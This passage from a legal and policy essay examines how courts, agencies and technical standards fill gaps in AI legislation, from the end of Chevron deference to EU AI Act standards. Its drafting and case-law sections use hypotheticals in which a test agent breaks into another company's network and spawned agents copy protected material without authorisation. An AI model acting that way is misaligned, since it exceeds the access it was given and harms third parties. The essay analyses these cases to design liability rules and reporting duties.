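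Justice Neil Gorsuch used the broadband reversals to argue that deference itself made the law unstable. He wrote that large companies can keep up with the changes and lobby for readings that suit them, but ordinary people cannot. One of his examples was Thomas Buffington, an Air Force veteran who lost years of disability pay because he did not know that a regulation required him to file a form. Critics of the ruling expect the end of deference to cause instability too. Andrew Mergen, quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), warned that the ruling would hurt industries that depend on clear signals from regulators.

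Roberts and Kagan disagreed more fundamentally about whether interpretation can always settle what a statute means. Roberts held that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when it is enacted, whereas Kagan described gaps that interpretation cannot close. Her account is closer to the theory of incomplete law, under which a judge who settles a point the text leaves open makes law as much as an agency would.

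The broadband reversals are a good argument for making Congress choose which questions to hand over, rather than giving agencies this power by default. Explicit delegation, however, requires legislators to guess which words will cause difficulty. In 1991 they could have let the FCC update the definition of an automatic dialler, but they had no particular reason to think it would need updating. Under *Chevron*, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term even if Congress had not foreseen the ambiguity.

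A legislature could restore that coverage by telling courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of any unclear term in an AI statute. Martinez argued that Congress has no power to do this, but the Congressional Research Service believes that Congress may enact some form of deference. Roberts based his opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can amend, although Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* also violated the Constitution. Until the Court decides whether Congress has this power, a drafter would be unwise to rely on such a clause alone.

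### Choosing the words of an AI statute

Under the federal rules as they now stand, small differences in wording decide who has the last word.

| Wording | Who settles what it means |
|---|---|
| "loss of control", without a definition | The court, which may give weight to the agency's view |
| "loss of control, as the office defines it by regulation" | The office, within limits that the court enforces |
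| "safeguards that the office considers appropriate" | Mostly the office, if it gives sound reasons |
| "reasonable safeguards", with no agency in charge | The court |
| power to "modify" the list of incidents | The office for moderate changes; the court decides what is moderate |

Open-ended statutory terms can still support an agency's rule when Congress has put the agency in charge of applying them. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld an FCC rule that makes telephone companies report breaches of customers' personal data. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) lists among the issues the meaning of "practice" in a section of the Communications Act that forbids unjust or unreasonable practices. Two judges accepted the FCC's authority. Judge Richard Griffin, who had written the broadband decision seven months earlier, dissented. A drafter who wants incident reporting to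 survive should write the statute so that the outcome does not depend on which judges hear the case.

Suppose a federal AI statute contained this clause:

> A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model to the office within 72 hours.

During a test, an agent breaks into another company's network and injures nobody. The developer does not report it, and argues that it never lost control because it could have shut the agent down at any time. The office disagrees. A judge would decide what "loss of control" means, perhaps two years after the break-in, and could reject the office's view even if it was reasonable. A second version moves the decision:

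> A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model to the office within 72 hours. The office shall define "loss of control" by regulation. The definition may cover any event in which a model acts outside limits its developer has set, and must cover unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. Until the office adopts a definition, the term covers every such event.

The break-in is now reportable from the first day, because the last sentence applies even if the office never writes a rule. If the office later excluded minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder on its developer's own server, a court would ask only whether the office had stayed within the clause and given sound reasons. A new administration could narrow the definition, as new administrations did with broadband, but it could not drop break-ins at other companies. The office would lose in court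 if it tried to cover a model that gives a user dangerous advice while staying within its developer's limits. It would also lose if it used the clause to license training runs, since the clause is about reports.

Under *McLaughlin*, courts presume that a defendant in an enforcement case can dispute an agency's reading of a law unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the statute could also require any challenge to the definition within 60 days and expressly bar later ones. Developers would then know sooner which definition to follow. But a company founded after the deadline would be bound by a definition it never had a chance to contest, so a longer period or an exception for new companies would be fairer.

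*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it does not govern how state courts review state agencies. New York's courts generally defer to an agency on questions that require its technical knowledge, but decide pure questions of statutory meaning themselves. They would therefore probably defer more to a careful definition of "loss of control" from DIGIT, the state's new AI office, than to DIGIT's view that "may consider" additional reporting requirements means "may impose" them. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets legislation for itself, but gives the Commission more room on complex technical assessments. The Commission could expect some latitude in judging whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but much less in arguing that the AI Act's exemption for testing ends when a model escapes.

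## Judicial interpretation and liability case by case

When no agency has power over a question, a judge alone must decide what the statute means. Judges cannot refuse to decide a case because the legislature overlooked it. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to do so because the law is silent or obscure commits an offence. Every gap that leads to a lawsuit therefore gets some answer, even if it is that the defendant did nothing unlawful.

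### How judges fill a gap

Judges mostly start with the text. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man paid a pilot to fly a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. Federal law punished moving a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include any self-propelled vehicle that did not run on rails. An aeroplane arguably fit that definition, but the Supreme Court held that in everyday speech a vehicle is something that moves on land. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

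Judges can also ask what problem the legislature wanted to solve. McBoyle might have lost on that approach, since a thief can get a plane out of a state even faster than a car. Purpose helps most where the wording is open to interpretation. It could help a court decide whether a developer has lost control of an agent it could have switched off, but it could not justify ignoring the words "death or bodily injury" in SB 53. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes some stronger tools. An American court may disregard a provision if applying it would be absurd, and may strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone.

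A judge who reasons by analogy applies a rule to a case its wording doesn't cover because the reason for the rule fits equally well. German judges do this routinely in civil cases. In criminal cases, the European Convention on Human Rights forbids it when it would harm the accused. The same principle protected Germany's electricity users. American judges get a similar result by resolving serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

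This limit matters for AI even though SB 53 and the RAISE Act carry civil penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act imposes criminal penalties on anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A developer whose test agent unexpectedly breaks into another company's systems may not have intended the break-in, and a judge could not convict the developer merely because the damage resembles what a hacker would cause. In Europe, a company fined under the AI Act might claim some of the same protection. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal for the purposes of a fair trial. An AI developer could build on that ruling to argue that the Commission may not stretch the Act's wording to the developer's disadvantage.

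Judges have more freedom in claims for damages. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. American manufacturers once owed this duty mainly to whoever bought from them directly, with exceptions for things like mislabelled poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a man had bought a car from a dealer and was injured when a wooden wheel collapsed. New York's highest court, without new legislation, extended the duty to any product that is dangerous if carelessly made. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California, also without new legislation, made manufacturers liable for defective products even when nobody can prove carelessness.

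Civil-law judges can go just as far. The French code forbids judges to lay down general rules, and formally their decisions bind only the parties. Yet in 1896 France's highest civil court used an 1804 clause about "things in one's keeping" to compensate the widow of a man killed by an exploding boiler, without proof of fault. In 1930 it applied the clause to a lorry that had run over a girl. Pistor and Xu report that around 1900 legislatures in England and Delaware changed their company statutes more often than legislatures in France and Germany did, although English and American judges had more freedom to adapt the law.

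Questions about the AI Act reach the Court of Justice of the European Union by two main routes, one of which is a reference from a national court. A national court that needs to know what the Act means can pause its case and refer the question, and a court whose decision nobody can appeal generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the Act, and the national court then decides the dispute. A reference takes about a year and a half on average. A court in Sofia sent one of the first in November 2024, in a dispute over a telephone company's automated billing.

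The other route matters more to model providers. A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase an AI Act fine.

### The argument for leaving gaps to courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that courts should be the main institution for governing new technology, partly because general principles outlast particular machines. Early American lift laws specified the strength of ropes, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. Those rules now look quaint, but the duty of reasonable care still applies to lifts. Defamation law likewise has never required a human author. A company that learns its model is spreading a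 falsehood about someone, and does nothing, could be liable under existing principles.

But a principle can last for centuries and still leave a developer unsure what to do. Dickinson gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, when nobody can trace the error to a particular design choice. A court could deny compensation, impose liability without fault, or presume carelessness and make the manufacturer disprove it. It could also compare the harm the AI causes with the average for all drivers, human and machine. Dickinson considers all of these workable and does not choose between them. Until a court chooses, "reasonable care" is a Type I gap, and the developer has to guess what it requires.

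Dickinson also argues that judges have better information than legislators, because a judge decides on known facts, after hearing two sides that each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, while a legislator has to predict. This is a real advantage, especially in the United States, where a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But Pistor and Xu point to a serious selection bias in the cases that reach trial and appeal. Before a case gets that far, someone has to know that they have suffered harm, connect it to the defendant, find a lawyer and refuse to settle. A family that has lost a child may do all this, but thousands of people who each lost $20 to a faulty AI agent probably won't. A near miss gives nobody a claim for damages.

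Dickinson also values litigation because it is "limited in scope". A poor decision by a trial judge binds only the parties, and even a state's highest court leaves other states free to disagree. Legislators can impose the same mistake on everyone. This argument is persuasive about mistaken rules, but waiting for a case is also risky. If a court first considers a dangerous practice after it has caused a catastrophe, even a narrow, correct ruling may come too late.

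The remaining argument is that early rules entrench large companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there, while its larger competitors could afford to comply. The argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. Litigation can also hurt small companies, since one long lawsuit may ruin a firm that did nothing wrong.

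Dickinson's main cautionary tale is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers and later extended to almost every internet-connected computer. Prosecutors and employers then used it against people who had merely broken an employer's rules on computer use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. This history supports Dickinson's warning about broad statutes on new technology, and it also shows how slowly courts can correct them. Federal appeals courts had disagreed on the point for years before the Supreme Court settled it, 35 years after the act passed.

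### When the harm exceeds the defendant's assets

A court that orders a company with $2 billion to pay $50 billion cannot collect the full amount. Pistor and Xu, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, write that liability encourages care as long as the harm is smaller than the defendant's assets. When the harm is larger, the company still stands to lose only what it owns.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2 percent.

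- For society, the safeguard saves 0.8 percent of $50 billion, or $400 million a year, four times its cost.
- For a company with $2 billion in assets, it saves 0.8 percent of $2 billion, or $16 million.

The company would need $12.5 billion for liability alone to make the safeguard worth buying, even if victims always sued and won. Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer could charge careless developers more, but insurers limit what they will cover. The problem is smaller for a company as rich as Google, though even full payment would not undo any deaths.

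### English investors and false prospectuses

Nineteenth-century England, the main historical case in Pistor and Xu, is a good test of the argument for courts because its judges had wide powers to develop the law. Companies raised money from the public by issuing a prospectus, which described the business and its prospects. Deceived investors could sue for breach of contract or for the tort of deceit, but judges had developed both for simpler dealings, such as the sale of a horse that the buyer could inspect. Investors had to rely on what the seller disclosed.

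The courts adapted, though usually one scheme at a time. In 1867 they considered a company that had not told investors about a contract making it responsible for its predecessor's debts. The judges found no liability because the statute did not require companies to disclose contracts. Parliament then made every prospectus list the dates of the company's contracts and the parties to them. According to Pistor and Xu, the lists confused investors more than they helped, because they did not show what was in the contracts or which ones mattered.

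In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company had told investors in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But it needed official consent, which it got for only part of the line. The company failed, and a shareholder sued the directors. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found for the directors because they had honestly believed the statement, and held that carelessness was not fraud. One judge, Lord Bramwell, thought it might be desirable to make companies guarantee the truth of a prospectus, but the existing law did not require this. The judges also feared that stricter liability would drive respectable people out of promoting companies.

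Parliament took only a year to respond to *Derry*. Under the Directors Liability Act 1890, directors had to pay for losses from an untrue statement in a prospectus unless they could show reasonable grounds for believing it. Courts and the legislature can therefore work together to close a gap quickly when a well-publicised case exposes it. But the act covered only the sale of securities, and the House of Lords did not open the way to liability for other careless statements until 1963, 74 years after *Derry*.

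Meanwhile, promoters could study each ruling and work around it. In 1873 the House of Lords held that directors were not liable under a prospectus to people who bought their shares later from other shareholders. A father and son promoting a Transvaal gold mine sent out a false prospectus, then planted a newspaper story about a rich discovery to get its readers to buy on the stock market. A court held them liable because the two steps formed a single scheme. It was 1996 before judges accepted more generally that a modern prospectus might also be meant for later buyers.

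Criminal law moved slowly too. An act of 1861 made it a crime for directors to publish false statements, but an appeal court did not confirm until 1931 that a prospectus could be false because of what it left out, even if every sentence in it was true.

Pistor and Xu conclude that better case law would not have removed the need for a regulator. But by their own figures, British public bodies had issued about 70 percent of the securities on the London market in 1853 and only 13.5 percent in 1900, so investors bought a great deal of private and foreign securities while the law lagged. That is reassuring about AI harms similar in size to investors' losses, such as bad financial advice, but much less so about a catastrophe.

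### Directors' duties

Courts have done better with company directors' duty of loyalty. In the 1930s Charles Guth, the president of a chain of American sweet shops called Loft, acquired most of the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and used Loft's money and staff to build it up. Delaware's Supreme Court did not need a statute that listed this manoeuvre. In 1939 it held that the opportunity had belonged to Loft and made Guth hand over the shares. Judges also leave room for honest mistakes. Under the business judgment rule, they do not normally second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest.

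Shareholders are well placed to sue because lawyers will often work for a share of the winnings and a court can often restore what a director took. Delaware also has a specialist business court whose judges hear such disputes constantly. The state's legislature still sometimes intervenes, as in 2025, when it made transactions involving conflicted directors and controlling shareholders easier to defend.

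Directors' duty of oversight can extend to safety. After contaminated ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a shareholder could sue the maker's directors for having no board-level system to oversee food safety. Shareholders of an AI developer could make a similar argument about dangerous models. But any damages would normally go to the company, and people harmed by the model would have to bring their own claims.

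### From orange groves to digital tokens

American securities law is a test case for whether an old judicial principle can handle a new technology. In 1933 Congress included the "investment contract" in its definition of a security but did not define the term. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a Florida company that sold plots of orange grove together with contracts to tend the trees and market the fruit. An investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Courts later applied this test to chinchilla breeding and payphones.

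In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began applying the Supreme Court's Howey test for investment contracts to digital tokens, which companies sell and buyers trade online. The test was flexible enough to apply to tokens, but judges disagreed on how. In July 2023 a judge in New York held that the company Ripple had sold investment contracts when it sold tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them anonymously on exchanges. Eighteen days later, another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction in a case against another company, Terraform. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, more than four years after the SEC sued, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement in that case.

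The Terraform case also shows that a defendant found liable may be unable to pay. The company's tokens collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion in market value. A jury found the company liable for fraud in April 2024, and it agreed to pay about $4.5 billion, but it was already bankrupt and could not pay anywhere near that amount.

In March 2026 the SEC, under new leadership, published an interpretation that most crypto assets are not themselves securities, although a company can still sell one as part of an investment contract. Courts do not have to accept this reading and still apply the *Howey* test. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in July 2025 to set a clearer boundary by statute. *Howey* supports Dickinson on how long a general principle can last, but companies and investors did not get a prompt answer from it, even with an agency bringing the cases.

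### What courts have decided about AI

Old legal principles have handled some small AI cases easily. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a form of liability the House of Lords opened up in 1963, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In another case, ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, but the only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI.

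The larger claims concern deaths and psychological harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and others after her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. Chatbot developers argue that limits on their chatbots would unconstitutionally restrict speech, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed, according to a statement from her side published by the Center for Humane Technology. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech.

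The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires assuming that the alleged facts are true and deciding whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Settlements can be good for families, but they leave later judges without a precedent.

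The biggest group of cases is in California. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, a National Law Review article (2026), reports that in February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists cases from Los Angeles as well as San Francisco. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

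The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to the consolidation order. The motion described eight of the suits, of which five concern deaths and four rely partly on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself show carelessness. Courts and legislatures can complement each other, because a clear statutory duty gives judges a standard to apply.

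Causation may be the hardest question for the plaintiffs. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years beforehand (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' theory that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could accept that the design was defective and still doubt that it caused his death.

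Harm to third parties raises a different question about duty. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to halt another suit, over a murder and suicide, while the state cases continue. He doubted that the state cases would resolve it (the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). He explained that a duty to warn depends on the risks a company knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence against others. He was deciding which court should proceed and did not rule on fault.

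Courts can also act before more harm occurs. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked and told OpenAI to give his chat logs to lawyers for the woman who sued (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Her lawyer said this took less than one business day, which is faster than any agency could make a rule. But she had to recognise the danger and sue first, and the order protects only her.

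Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for a woman with epilepsy, who later died, to reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). As of early December 2026, no American appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. The EU is settling the product question by legislation. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software, including AI, counts as a product, and courts can presume a defect or causation in some technically complex cases.

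Judges have decided even less about agents. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but an appeals court soon suspended the order. That agent was acting for users who had asked it to shop, and existing law is harder to apply to one that breaks into a stranger's network on its own initiative. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user asking an AI for a market report and the AI creating other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and the user and the developer can each say they neither intended nor foresaw the copying.

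Since January 2026, California has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation. No court appears to have ruled on who must pay for the Hugging Face break-in, and none will if the companies settle privately.

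## Technical standards and codes of practice

An AI developer can know little about what a duty of "reasonable care" requires until a court applies it. A technical standard, a written specification that a committee of specialists agrees on, can supply that detail in advance, such as how thick a boiler's wall must be or how to test a toy's paint for lead. Many companies follow standards because customers or insurers expect it, but a standard gains legal force only through a legislature, a regulator or a court.

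### How a standard acquires legal force

A law can order companies to follow a standard. American nuclear regulations, for example, require power stations to build and inspect parts of their reactors to a code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Federal regulators adopt a particular edition of the code, which remains law until they adopt a new one.

A law can also set a broad goal and presume that anyone who follows the standard has met it. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets the goal. The EU has written much of its product law this way since 1985, with "essential requirements" in the legislation and the technical detail in standards.

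A court can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. American courts generally count compliance with an industry standard in a defendant's favour, but they do not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic case on industry practice, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their coal barges off New Jersey. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that follows every published standard could be held liable for the same reason.

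Four competing kinds of text now spell out what the AI statutes require: harmonised standards, codes of practice, companies' own safety frameworks and common specifications. The European Commission writes common specifications itself as substitutes for harmonised standards, and adopts them as implementing acts.

| Text | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption that the provider meets the requirements it covers, once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal |
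| Common specification | The Commission | The same presumption; a provider of a high-risk system that departs from it must justify an equivalent solution |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but without a presumption |
| Company safety framework | The developer | None by itself, though SB 53 makes large developers follow the framework they publish |

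### From request to presumption

One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has gone through every stage of the EU's process. The Commission first requested standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and issued a revised request in June 2025. The requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. They do this work in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they set up in June 2021.

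European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, but they do not vote or draft. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It still had no legal effect under the Act, because the Commission first had to check that it met the Act's requirements. The presumption began on 14 October, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The process took almost three and a half years from the first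 request.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite that applies across all sectors. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. If a company that makes recruitment software follows it, the company's quality management system is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but the company still has to show separately that the software is accurate enough and that a person can oversee it.

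The Act lets the Commission write common specifications when the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that neglects fundamental rights or departs from the request. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, because it valued the agreement that committees reach between industry and other groups. It preferred to issue guidance in the meantime, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

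The Commission cannot yet use this fallback for general-purpose models. It must request a standard before it can replace one, and it had not requested any for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

### The delay

The original deadline for the high-risk standards was April 2025. That month CEN-CENELEC said the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Parliament's researchers give the revised deadline as August 2025, but a timeline from the Council of the European Union gives it as August 2026. The standards bodies missed both dates for every standard except EN 18286.

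CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed those drafts to be published after a successful vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual second vote. The target was the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October, about 18 months after the original deadline, the other standards were still in development.

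Parliament and the Council responded by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with those two dates as the latest start. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies can plan around them, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

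Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The criticism seems fair about the standards, since changing the date does not speed up the committees writing them. The amending regulation even adds to their work by requiring the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and other EU product laws.

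In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform, which would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it may use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Four years is still a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist four years before the proposal.

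Delay matters more under this system than for an ordinary technical guide. The AI Act left Type I gaps for standards to fill, and when the standards did not arrive, the legislators suspended the related duties. A legislature that relies on standards, like one that relies on an agency, therefore needs a default in the statute, such as a simpler set of rules that the regulator can publish on its own.

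### Private texts that form part of EU law

A dispute about crushed rock established the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction, an Irish company, had built a youth centre in Dublin on rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. A harmonised standard covered this kind of material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether that court could interpret a text written by a private body.

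In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard. The standard formed part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published its reference, and because EU law gave it legal effects. But the Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that follows such a standard may satisfy the regulator and still lose a private lawsuit.

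Standards bodies usually sell their standards and claim copyright in them, so people could be subject to EU law that they had to pay to read. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, holding that the public interest in access outweighed the commercial interests because the standards formed part of EU law.

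The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286, but it holds that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law and remain protected. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the Court had left open whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. The public gains a right to see a standard only after the committee has made its choices.

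The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and about who sits on the committee. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

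After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not satisfy the legislation. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it, but it cannot rewrite the standard. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Courts can also interpret the standard, but the two rulings do not settle whether a judge could annul its technical content.

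### Value choices in technical terms

Many requirements in AI law sound technical but involve a choice between people's interests. In an invented example, a government uses AI to look for fraud among 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

| Setting | Honest claimants flagged | Fraudulent claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4,950 (5%) | 900 (90%) |
| Cautious | 990 (1%) | 600 (60%) |

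The cautious setting spares 3,960 honest people an investigation and misses 300 more frauds. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they are not trained to judge which setting is right. A standard that fixed a maximum error rate would settle that choice for every agency that used it.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced an early correction.

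The AI Act also leaves standards bodies to resolve conflicts between its goals. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight, but the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. Definitions can conflict too. The Commission refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, partly because the standard defines "risk" differently from the Act. International management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm, so a company could manage risk well under the standard and still harm its customers.

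Just Security's main complaint is that official standards are missing, so companies make these decisions instead. Standards therefore do not necessarily take the decisions away from elected politicians. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough, and its paperwork may become the benchmark that courts and regulators later use. Critics can at least object to a public standard if its error rate is questionable.

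American employment law suggests that a technical text can settle such a question openly. Federal guidelines of 1978 tell employers how to detect discrimination in hiring tests. If a test passes 50 percent of men, a pass rate below 40 percent for women generally counts as evidence of a problem, because it is less than four-fifths of the men's rate. The fraction is public, so people can dispute it. But the guidelines were written with paper tests in mind, and no agency has written an equivalent for AI.

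The Commission's review offers some protection, but under its checklist a standard should both leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law. These aims conflict when a committee considers an acceptable error rate, because setting the rate interprets the law and omitting it leaves the choice to each company. The legislature or the Commission could resolve this by setting the acceptable level and asking the committee only how to measure it. That would work for benefit fraud, where agencies can count errors. It would be much harder for the risk that a model escapes human control, because nobody can yet measure it reliably.

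### Products that change after sale

EU product law developed around products such as toys, lifts and machinery. The manufacturer checks the product, declares that it meets the requirements and sells it, and a new assessment is necessary only after a substantial modification. This works well for a lift, but less well for an AI system that learns new behaviour from its users.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier scholars with the objection that the AI Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved. AI agents strain all of these assumptions because they plan their own steps, use outside tools and adjust to the results. An agent that ranks job applicants and remembers which candidates the recruiters liked may rank people quite differently after six months, even if its maker never issued an update. It is unclear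 when such drift becomes a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

The Act partly accounts for this. Its definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that adapt after deployment. Foreseeable changes that a provider describes in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. According to Nannini and colleagues, providers following the draft standard on risk management must consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness.

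A standard can also limit what an agent is able to do, even if nobody can guarantee how it will behave. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the AI model. For example, a recruitment agent might be allowed to rank applicants, while separate software prevents it from sending a rejection without a person's approval. An inspector could test that limit before sale, and it would still hold after the agent's preferences drifted.

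Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A legislature might reasonably want to keep a system off the market if its maker cannot tell how it has changed, at least when the system decides who gets a job, though one could also call this a failure of the law to keep up with technology.

The more serious difficulty is that standards take a long time to revise. Security researchers published major surveys of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle for the AI Act's cybersecurity standard, so the drafts did not reflect their findings. Once a standard is published, companies have a reason to follow its text rather than the latest research, because the presumption of conformity depends on the text.

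### Can a code absorb a new capability?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test of whether a text outside the statute can keep up. Work began on 30 September 2024. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published three drafts before releasing the final text on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives found the code adequate on 1 August.

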